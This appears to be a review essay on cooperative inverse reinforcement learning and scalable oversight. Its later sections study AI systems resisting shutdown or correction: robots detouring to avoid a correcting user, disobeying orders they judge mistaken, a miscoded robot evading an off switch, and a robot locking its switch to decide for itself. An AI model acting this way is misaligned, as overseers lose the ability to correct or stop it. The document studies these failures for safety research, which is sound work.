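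The reduction also implies that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ. The best decision in a POMDP depends only on the current belief about the hidden state, and the coordinator and the robot hold the same belief because they see the same things. The robot therefore needs to keep only one probability for each candidate goal, not a record of who mopped on which day.

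The problem is still hard to solve. A rule for the human has to specify an action for every possible θ, so the coordinator has |Aᴿ| × |Aᴴ|^|Θ| options in each round. If each player has four actions, the coordinator has 64 options for two possible goals and more than four million for ten. Later algorithms avoid most of this growth, but POMDPs are hard to solve even with few actions.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies games in which each round is a single exchange: the human sees θ and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. The paper proves that even in these games, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would earn in the long run, unless RP = NP. That would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for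 a huge class of problems for which nobody has found any.

### Paperclips and staples

People often teach a robot by demonstrating a task and then letting the robot work alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated this as a CIRL game with a learning phase and a deployment phase, and used a small example to show that the usual assumption about demonstrations fails.

A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely at first. The person goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

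Suppose the person acts as an expert would in IRL and ignores the robot. The person makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It gets no further evidence, so its best policy is to act as if θ were the average, 0.25, which follows from a result Ramachandran and Amir had proved for uncertain rewards. At θ = 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because they are worth 50 and 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

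Now take a person with θ = 0.49, who likes staples very slightly better and knows how the robot will respond.

| The person makes | The robot makes | Total | Value at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92 × 0.51 = 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 × 0.49 + 51 × 0.51 = 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92 × 0.49 = 45.08 |

Two staples would be the best choice for someone working alone, since they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. Choosing one of each gives up 0.02 but stops the robot from making 90 staples, which raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

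The same comparison shows when the sacrifice is worth making. One of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, because θ and 1 − θ add up to one. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ). The two are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. The person should make one of each between the two thresholds, whereas an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. The robot then has no reason to change its responses, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

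This example proves the paper's third theorem, that in some games a person facing a robot that expects expert demonstrations does better by giving another kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned engineers that experienced users of a robot that learns from demonstrations will probably start to teach it, and so violate its learning algorithm's assumption that they are giving expert demonstrations.

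The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit of teaching, which is very small in this example. Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns 69 with expert demonstrations and about 69.27 with teaching. Teaching achieves nearly all of the possible gain, since a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average to only 69.28.

A NIPS reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities. It does in this example, but not in general. If the robot could make only two items, like the person, then at θ = 0.49 the person should just make two staples, which would lead to a total of 4 × 0.51 = 2.04, while making one of each would lead to a total of 2. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment, both players steered the same robot, and teaching made a large difference.

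### The limits of an expert's example

Ten years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculated how much a robot can learn from a single expert action in the same kind of game. Suppose that the robot gives one goal a probability of b and a rival goal 1 − b. The person's action is one of k equally good best actions under the first goal, and one of m under the rival, where m is at least as large as k. A perfect expert picks among the best actions at random, so by Bayes' rule the robot's belief in the first goal becomes

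mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

This is less than 1, and assuming an even more rational expert cannot raise it.

Their example is a building task. Two blocks are stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the rival shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person therefore has one correct move if they want the first shape (k = 1) and two if they want the rival (m = 2). If the robot's initial belief in the first shape is b = 0.2 and the person puts a block at the side, that belief rises to 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. The rival shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top, which is wrong if the person wanted the first shape. Putting a block on top wouldn't have helped that person either. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the first shape cannot get it.

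The robot can solve this problem by expecting the person to teach it. A person who wanted the rival shape would put the block on top, because a block at the side might leave the robot unsure whether they wanted the first shape. A robot that reasons this way takes a block at the side as a clear sign of the first shape, however low b was. Unlike in the paperclip example, people who want the rival shape can build it just as well while giving a clear signal, by starting at the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that if every goal has an unambiguous signal that people can give without doing any worse, one round of such reasoning gives the optimal pair of policies for the whole game.

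However, the robot must be right about how people reason. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used demonstrations from 60 people and found that a robot that expected people to teach inferred their goals no more accurately than one that interpreted their behaviour literally, even when they were trying to teach.

### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the value of teaching in a simulated navigation task. A robot starts in the middle of a grid. The human steers it for the first half of the time, and then it restarts from a random cell and steers itself. The reward in each cell depends on how close the cell is to certain points on the map, and θ gives each point a weight between −1 and 1. The robot learns by maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people are more likely to take paths with higher rewards, much as in the noisy-rationality model.

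Calculating the ideal demonstration would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the robot will end up trying to match the feature totals of the demonstration. A teacher can therefore work out which totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and choose a path that comes close to them without losing too much reward on the way:

choose the path τ that maximises φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

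Here φ(τ) is the feature totals along the path, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect, and η is the weight the teacher puts on being understood. With η = 0, the teacher is an ordinary expert.

They drew 500 reward functions at random and gave the robot both kinds of demonstration for each, once with three features and once with ten. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward that the robot loses by acting on the reward function it inferred and not on the true one. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages:

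| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Distance between inferred and true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

In the paper's example, the expert goes straight to the best spot on the map and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The teacher visits both good areas. This matters because the robot later starts from a random cell, which may be much closer to the second-best area.

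With ten features, teaching cut regret by almost three quarters, but the robot's inferred rewards were only slightly closer to the true ones. A robot can apparently act well without knowing the reward function accurately, as long as it is right about the parts that affect its decisions.

One NIPS reviewer wondered whether expert demonstrations did so badly because the robot saw only one of them. This seems likely to explain part of the gap. Several expert paths from different starting cells would have led to different good areas, and the robot would have learned about those areas without deliberate teaching. But the person would have had to give more demonstrations, and researchers on supervision are trying to save people's time.

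In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. If the robot expects perfect behaviour, the teacher can't show it which reward function is right, because many reward functions have the same best path. If the robot allows for some noise, it can also learn from small differences between paths.

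The expert and the teacher in these experiments were both programs, not people, and the teacher's program was built around the robot's learning algorithm. Another reviewer said that only an experiment with real data would show that CIRL works in practice. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), a paper from a different group at the same conference, provided some evidence about people. It reported two experiments in which people systematically changed their demonstrations when they were teaching a task and not just doing it, and found that standard IRL algorithms learned better as a result. This supports the claim that people teach when they have a reason to, but not that they teach as well as the program did.

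### Agreeing on what an action means

An optimal pair of policies is the best the human and the robot could achieve if they could agree on everything before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this is not possible with real people, since no one can program a person to follow one half of a jointly computed plan. They thought computing such a pair might still help to train people as teachers. They left open, for later work, how two independent players arrive at compatible policies.

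There can be many such pairs, which is a problem. Hadfield-Menell gives an example in which some people like lava and others dislike it just as strongly, but their tastes are otherwise the same. There is no lava where the person demonstrates, and several paths there are equally good. Later the robot must choose between a region with lava and one without. If the person picks a path at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Neither player can improve on this alone, because the person gains nothing by picking a path deliberately while the robot ignores the choice, and the robot has no reason to pay attention to a random choice.

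Both would do better with a code in which one path means "I like lava" and another means "I don't". The opposite code would work equally well. But if the person uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot picks the wrong region every time, which is worse than guessing.

Hadfield-Menell discussed the same trade-off in an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, who pointed out that a person with a keyboard could simply type out the reward function. Hadfield-Menell agreed that a code can carry almost unlimited information about a person's goals, but called it extremely brittle, because a small mismatch between the person's code and the robot's could lead the robot to do the opposite of what the person wants. When a robot learns by watching someone do a task normally, it learns less, but it relies only on the person doing roughly what they want to do. The damage then depends to some extent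 on the size of the person's mistakes.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed in 2026 that two players can find a workable code by repeated play, even if θ changes from round to round. The human makes a plan for both players, follows their own part of it, and rarely changes it. The assistant tries different responses to each human action and increasingly favours the ones that have recently earned the most reward. Over T rounds, their total reward falls short of 63% of the best possible by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on how the human will announce a change of plan, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T.

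The assistant's part is simple because it needs to know only its available actions and the reward after each round, although the robot in the 2016 game never saw that reward. The human must repeatedly solve an optimisation problem over all the goals and actions, which hardly anyone teaching a robot to clean an office would do.

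## Early answers on how the two are related

Amodei and colleagues discussed CIRL in *Concrete Problems* as a way to avoid side effects, but did not mention it in their section on scalable oversight. Other researchers have since classified it as a method of supervision, as an alternative to the usual methods, or as a framework that contains all of them. Some argued for their classification, while others only included CIRL in a list.

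### A way to avoid side effects

A side effect is a change that a machine causes while pursuing its goal, such as when a robot knocks over a vase while moving a box. Amodei and colleagues reasoned that side effects matter because they harm somebody's interests, and that there is no need to prevent one that everyone likes. A robot that understood what the people around it want could tell the harmful side effects from the rest, and CIRL was one way to build such a robot. They added that practical systems were still far from having a rich enough model to do this.

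"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning under side effects, not scalable oversight, which fits the view that it and scalable oversight address different problems. Side effects happen when the designer has left something out of the objective, such as not breaking a vase in the robot's path. Scalable oversight is for designers who could evaluate the right objective but can't do so often.

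The two problems overlap, though. Scarce supervision is one cause of side effects, because a manager who only has time to check for visible dirt will miss the broken vase.

CIRL is also not the only answer to side effects. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell how side effects relate to inverse reward design, a method in which the robot treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer meant. Hadfield-Menell replied that side effects were a problem and inverse reward design was a solution, and that he didn't want to rule out other solutions. For instance, designers can train a robot to preserve its ability to put things back. The robot then avoids breaking the vase because the damage can't be undone, without inferring whether anyone cares about vases. In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applied methods from this research on cautious agents to the oversight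 of deployed AI agents, so researchers no longer separate side effects from scalable oversight as much as *Concrete Problems* did.

### A requirement and a way to meet it

Open Philanthropy's list of research topics separates the goals of reward learning from its methods. Scalable supervision is one of five goals. A method should also converge on the right behaviour as data and computing power grow, let operators correct the system at every stage, allow the system to outperform people, and make use of existing material such as videos and text. The methods include IRL, imitation learning and learning from human feedback. The list does not mention CIRL, which would presumably belong with IRL.

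If this is right, researchers can compare methods by how much human effort they need. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid experiment is one such comparison. In it, one instructive demonstration taught the robot far more than one expert demonstration did.

A method could use very little human time and still be dangerous. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, can learn from recordings of people's everyday activities and can surpass the people it learns from, but it depends heavily on its model of humans. Open Philanthropy warned that a wrong model could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour.

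Jan Leike and colleagues described a similar relationship in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for reward modelling, which trains agents on a reward model learned from user feedback. They used "scalable oversight" to mean training an agent with sparse human feedback, and considered it a narrower version of the problem of aligning an agent with its user. They described CIRL as a formal model of reward modelling.

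One idea Leike and colleagues took from CIRL was a latent reward, which the agent tries to maximise but cannot see. They argued that this helps on tasks where people cannot consistently give feedback on everything the agent does. In a CIRL game, the robot does not have to wait for a rating, because everything the manager does is evidence about the reward. If the manager mops a floor that needed mopping anyway, the robot learns about the reward without taking any extra time from the manager. This is a good reason to think that CIRL could help with the version of scalable supervision concerned with saving people's time.

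They also worried that CIRL replaces the task of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a good prior, and that it assumes users know their own preferences. Both problems would reduce the savings, because a robot with a poor prior needs more evidence, and a person who has to work out what they want before answering is back to slow, laborious evaluation.

### A part of supervision

The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference, lists CIRL twice. It appears once under human imitation, as a kind of IRL, and once under scalable oversight, alongside semi-supervised reinforcement learning and informed oversight. The two descriptions are almost identical but differ on when the robot learns a person's values. It may learn them up front, or it may go on learning while it works under the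 person's control.

A CIRL game allows for both. But Mallah gave no reason why learning on the job should make oversight scale, and it might make scaling harder. A robot that keeps learning continues to need a person to learn from, so it could take up more of a manager's time than one the manager trains for a day and then leaves alone.

Ji and colleagues did give a reason for counting CIRL as scalable oversight in their survey *AI Alignment* (2023). They say scalable oversight is needed because frequent human evaluation is expensive and complex behaviour is hard to judge, which correspond to the cost and competence versions. Of the five frameworks they present, four use AI systems to extend human feedback. The fifth is CIRL, which in their view tries to remove the machine's incentive to game oversight rather than to strengthen the oversight itself.

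One early argument is that most methods implicitly treat the people who give feedback as outside the machine's environment. Because these people are actually part of it, a machine that maximises a reward signal may be able to raise its reward by manipulating them or tampering with the signal. A CIRL robot's objective is the person's true reward, which manipulation does not change. Deceiving the person would only spoil the robot's own source of information about that reward.

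Christiano worked through a similar case in an essay on the website Arbital, without mentioning CIRL. A robot has to deliver an item. Given what it has seen so far, there is a 60% chance that the user wants the item at home and a 40% chance that they want it at the office. Delivering to the right address is worth 1 and delivering to the wrong one is worth 0. One route to the user's home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and if the user sees the robot heading for the wrong address, they will say so.

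Suppose the robot picks the reward function that best explains its observations, "deliver to the home", and maximises that. If it avoids the restaurant, it is certain to earn a reward of 1 under that function. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, which counts as 0, so it expects only 0.6. The robot would therefore accept a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.4 to avoid correction.

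Now suppose the robot's objective is to deliver the item wherever the user really wants it, but it is uncertain where that is. Passing the restaurant is worth 1, while avoiding it is now worth 0.6 because the robot will deliver to the wrong place 40% of the time. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.4 on a detour to *get* the correction.

A CIRL robot behaves in this second way, which supports Ji and colleagues. But the example assumes that the designers have managed to build a robot with that objective and that the user knows where the item should go. Someone choosing between two long pieces of code may sincerely approve the worse one. A robot with no incentive to deceive would still learn the wrong lesson from that approval unless its model of the human allowed for the mistake, and Ji and colleagues mention that an accurate model is hard to get. Removing the incentive to game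 oversight would be valuable, but it doesn't help people judge work they cannot understand.

Russell has continued to defend CIRL on these grounds. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, calls assistance games a promising alternative to RLHF because they remove incentives for deceptive behaviour. The paper acknowledges that researchers had explored these games only in simple settings. The argument is much the same as Ji and colleagues', but the paper presents assistance games as a replacement for the most common form of human supervision, not as a way of scaling it.

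Many recent overviews of scalable oversight leave CIRL out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines scalable oversight as human evaluation of an agent's behaviour with help from an AI assistant. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the proposals into three types: building up training signals from simpler subtasks, having a powerful model give feedback according to human-written principles, and debate between AI systems. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) adds market-making and self-critique but not CIRL. Rohin Shah has worked on assistance games, but *Human-AI Complementarity*, which he wrote with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, treats scalable oversight (there called "amplified oversight") as research on how people can keep evaluating AI systems whose work is increasingly hard to verify.

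These omissions seem to follow from how researchers now define scalable oversight. If it means helping a person evaluate a machine's work, CIRL is not a form of it, because nobody in a CIRL game gets such help. This definition leaves open whether CIRL would reduce the need for evaluation. Shallow Review's map of safety research has a separate page on the topic, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, which describes the aim as finding out what can go wrong when people are directly involved in training a model, and making it easier for the model to learn what they want. Many researchers on supervision would describe their own aims the same way.

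### Inferring goals to earn approval

Besides uncertainty about the goal, Christiano's other remedy for the delivery robot was to have it do what its user would approve of. Such a robot wouldn't avoid the user to escape correction, because the user would obviously object to that. Christiano thought both remedies were viable. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, he argued more generally that seeking approval and inferring goals are complementary. He was answering researchers who thought machines should learn people's goals directly and who had three objections to approval.

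One objection was that goals are easier to learn, because the simplest description of how someone behaves is often a goal together with a model of the world. Christiano replied by imagining an agent that has to win the approval of an alien overseer. The agent could watch the aliens, use IRL to work out what they value, and help them get it. It might start with a different strategy or eventually find a better one, but in the long run it should earn at least about as much approval as this strategy would.

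Another objection was that ratings are expensive, whereas data on human behaviour are plentiful. Christiano answered that the machine needs only enough ratings to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes the overseer wants. It can learn what those outcomes are by watching people. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the machine gives this hypothesis a probability of 50%. It can predict each rating correctly 95% of the time if the hypothesis is true, but only 50% of the time if ratings have nothing to do with outcomes. After five correct predictions, the probability rises to about 96%, whereas five ratings would not be nearly enough to teach the machine from scratch which of its actions are good.

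The last objection was that a machine guided by approval can never make better decisions than its overseer's judgment allows. Christiano answered that an overseer judging a much cleverer machine could get help from another approval-directed machine. He saw reason for optimism as long as the person and the assistant together were smart enough to evaluate the action. IRL offers another way to exceed human performance, by separating the rational part of human decisions from the errors and then combining the rational part with better algorithms and a better model of the world. Christiano found this appealing but thought it remained to be seen whether it could work.

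Christiano preferred an approval-seeking machine over one that starts with IRL, even if the approval-seeking machine would end up using IRL anyway, because it can stop using IRL where IRL goes wrong. Suppose a manager clears their own desk every evening, and a robot infers that the manager wants empty desks. If the robot maximises this inferred reward, it will throw out a colleague's papers. An approval-seeking robot treats the inferred reward as an approximation, predicts that the manager would object, and leaves the papers alone. It can also look for better ways to infer goals, judging each method by whether it finds actions that people approve of.

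This account of how the two could fit together is persuasive: IRL reduces the number of ratings the machine needs, and the ratings correct IRL's mistakes. But it works only if the overseer can recognise a mistake. IRL might correctly infer that an amateur chess player wants to win, but a program that also needed the amateur's approval might drop a winning move that the amateur didn't understand. Enough help from an assistant could prevent this, but the method would then depend on the assistant, and providing such help is the competence version of scalable supervision.

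Christiano was writing about plain IRL, and his contrast is weaker for CIRL, because a CIRL robot is also uncertain about the reward and would take the manager's objection as evidence that empty desks are not the goal. However, it can only choose among the reward functions its designers included, and it interprets the objection through the human model they gave it. An approval-seeking machine could in principle abandon both that set of reward functions and that human model.

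### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much an overseer can check also depends on which goals the machine is trying to learn. Christiano distinguished between *ambitious* and *narrow* value learning. An ambitious learner tries to learn what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. It might pursue very different subgoals from those the person would choose. A narrow learner tries to learn what the person is trying to do now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

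People can usually check a narrow learner's work, so the main difficulty in supervising it is the time this takes, which a machine that infers goals from a few observations will reduce. An ambitious learner has to apply the values it inferred to completely unfamiliar situations and to questions on which people contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. People might not be able to tell whether it had got those values right, even after a very long inspection.

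The parameter θ in a CIRL game can stand for either kind of goal, and a robot may have trouble telling the two apart. Mallah called it an outstanding challenge for CIRL to determine which parts of an inferred value function are only means to an end, which are incidental and which are deep values. A robot that sees a manager mop every evening might conclude that the manager values mopping, clean floors or the approval of visitors.

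Narrow learning looks easier, though people's everyday goals may seem a waste of a machine that can plan much better than they can. Christiano thought narrow learning could achieve more than it first appears to, because people's current goals include understanding the world better and keeping control of their AI systems, and with enough AI assistants they could carry out very sophisticated plans. Ji and colleagues, citing work by Ajeya Cotra, similarly describe a supervision method called amplification, in which a person works with many copies of an AI system and developers train the next system to imitate the whole team. Developers train each system using only narrow techniques, and the more ambitious plans come from the person's use of many copies. Narrow IRL could be one of those techniques, which would make goal inference part of supervision.

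### Every method as a CIRL game

Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, gave CIRL a much larger role. Micah Carroll, then at the University of California, Berkeley, mentioned scalable supervision as something to consider when assessing a method, and then recast every method in the survey as a CIRL game:

| Method | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
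| Imitation | Demonstrates the behaviour | Copies it, assuming that this earns a high reward |
| IRL | Acts as an expert | Infers the reward, then maximises it |
| Inverse reward design | Writes a reward that works in test environments | Treats it as evidence and acts cautiously elsewhere |
| RLHF | Compares pairs of clips | Chooses informative pairs and updates its estimate of the reward |
| Amplification | Splits tasks into parts and combines the answers | Imitates this, round after round, then answers questions |
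| Debate | Asks a question and judges the arguments | Argues both sides and learns from the verdict |

The recasting clarifies what each method expects of the person. Carroll pointed out that ordinary IRL does not use the person's willingness to help, whereas an RLHF system can select the most informative comparisons for the person to make.

Fitting these methods into the CIRL framework does not show that they all solve one problem. Almost any way of training a machine involves a person who knows something about the goal and a machine that has to act on limited evidence, so almost any method would fit. Fitting them in also leaves out important parts of some methods. In debate, two AI systems compete to convince a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Carroll treats the two systems as one player who shares the judge's reward, which omits the competition. The judge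 also needs help because they don't know the answer, whereas in the CIRL game of 2016 the person sees the whole state of the world, and the only thing anyone needs to find out is θ.

Carroll acknowledged that CIRL assumes the person has full information and chooses actions with the robot's beliefs in mind, and that it ignores *bounded rationality*, the limits on people's time, information and reasoning ability. Carroll thought that amplification and debate depended less on ideal human behaviour, because they try to create settings where people can deliberate carefully. The survey concludes that none of the methods could clearly solve the alignment problem at scale, and that most of their non-computational problems came from their assumptions about people.

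Hadfield-Menell was similarly cautious on AXRP in 2021. Like Carroll, he described imitation as one type of solution to an assistance game, but he called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. He did not think designing current systems as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because existing methods could not track the necessary kinds of uncertainty.

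The next step that excited him most was to include the effort of thinking. Most existing models include a penalty for a person's actions but none for working out what they want. They therefore leave out the limit faced by an office manager who cannot spend three hours inspecting every cleaning. If the game included a penalty for thinking, the person would also have to decide how hard to think. Someone about to click on a link needn't think much if the worst outcome is a bad article, but should think harder if the click determines which links they will see in future. The robot would have to convince the person that a question was worth the effort.

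## What the robot must assume about the human

In CIRL, a robot that is unsure of the goal has a reason to accept correction, and it can infer the goal from what people do. Both benefits depend on the human model, the robot's assumption about how a person's goals produce that person's actions. If the model is wrong, the robot may overrule a person who is right, or learn the wrong goal from a person who behaves sensibly.

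### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself running even if it has no survival instinct. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its off switch alone. They used a small CIRL game in which the robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

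- It can act at once, without consulting anyone. The expected value is E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A person who makes no mistakes lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting therefore earns U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is

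E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the cleaning robot is about to throw out a stack of papers. Using invented numbers, say it assigns a 0.6 probability to the papers being rubbish, which would make throwing them out worth +10, and a 0.4 probability to somebody needing them, which would make it worth −10.

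Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching off: 0

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits, although nobody programmed it to obey, because the person's decision shows whether U is positive. That information is worth 4 points here. A robot that already knew U would gain nothing by waiting.

The argument holds only if the person's choice depends on U. If a power cut stopped the robot half the time, regardless of what the papers were, waiting would earn 0.5 × 2 = 1, less than the 2 the robot would earn by acting at once.

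### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision at a rate of ε, whether the papers are rubbish or not. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 only while ε is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so the limit falls to 0.05. In general, with equal stakes on both sides, a robot that gives the good outcome a probability of p (above one half) waits only while

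ε < 1 − p

The right-hand side is the robot's chance of being wrong, so the robot defers only to someone it estimates makes fewer mistakes than it does.

The robot has less reason to accept correction when the human is more likely to be wrong than it is. An office manager probably knows better than the robot which papers matter, but a person reviewing long and difficult code from a more capable system may well be wrong more often than the system. The incentive to accept correction therefore weakens in the competence version of scalable supervision, where the human has the most difficulty judging the work.

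Sometimes the robot should refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident car to ignore a safety engineer, because it depends only on how reliable the robot believes the person to be.

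Their own model of human error is kinder to deference than a fixed ε. They assume noisy rationality, so the person lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 0.3, the person is wrong about 5% of the time if U is +10 or −10, and about 43% of the time if U is +1 or −1. A robot that is 60% sure would wait for the person's decision in the first case and act at once in the second. This is a reasonable model of people who slip up through inattention. It suits people who cannot understand the work much less well, because higher stakes don't make code easier to read.

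If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The left term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The right term is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random.

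Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated customers who gave the robot a noisy signal of what they wanted. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Increasing σ² beyond that level made the robot more likely to wait but less valuable, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Orders the robot should disobey

Most supervision involves more than an off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a person who orders a robot to take particular actions and a robot that decides each time whether to comply. They proved that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a robot that infers the person's preferences from their orders can earn more reward than an obedient one, because it can ignore mistaken orders. As it learns, it comes to follow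 only the orders that are best for the person. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can gain in the long run by inferring their preferences, but the longer it takes to learn them.

This argument for disobedience assumes that the robot's model is right. Suppose the model covers dirt and clutter but not noise, and the manager orders the robot to stop vacuuming because of a meeting next door. No combination of preferences about dirt and clutter can explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and keeps vacuuming.

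Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots that lacked some of the features that mattered disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still outperformed the one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

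They also found a partial remedy, a robot that picks the preferences that make the orders so far most likely. Its actions don't depend on β, because changing β only rescales the estimated preferences and leaves the best action the same. This robot is also at least as ready to obey a first order as any other robot that acts on inferred preferences.

A robot with the right features would nearly always choose to obey an order if it had received no others, so a robot can use its early orders to test its model. It obeys the first ten and, for each one, works out whether it would have complied if that order had been the only one. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually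 decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

### When the robot's reward function contains an error

The proof that the robot will respect the off switch assumes that the robot's model is right, but people want the switch mainly in case the model is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection using the example of a simple programming error.

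In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. A robot with this error calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 whatever θ is. It is still uncertain about θ and learns from the person, but nothing it could learn about θ would make it choose the safe action.

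The faulty robot meets θ = 1 in 5% of cases and loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to respond to it, because the robot compares 0 for shutting down with 2 + 52θ for carrying on.

Carey then considered a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The person can ask for the safe action and follow up with a shutdown order. A correct robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route where nobody can give it the order, if one exists. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correct robot shut down, so nothing gets done. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off. If the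 robot can gain even a little by avoiding the switch, for example by using the switch's parts for another purpose, it will do so.

Milli and colleagues' test would not catch every such fault either. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

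The 10% figure is invented, but a faulty robot ignores the person however rare such robots are. A defender of CIRL can reply that the robot should also have been uncertain about the sign. Carey argued that designers would then have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that computing with so many possibilities requires shortcuts, which may contain their own errors. Carey preferred a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it. Carey thought a CIRL model could probably describe such a robot, so the objection applies only to relying on uncertainty by itself.

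### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, to relying on a machine's uncertainty.

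Suppose the cleaning robot with the stack of papers can also lock its off switch, study the office until it knows whether anyone needs the papers, and then do what is best. If studying doesn't reduce the payoff, this plan is worth 6. That equals the value of waiting for a person who never errs and exceeds the 6 − 10ε of waiting for one who sometimes does. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

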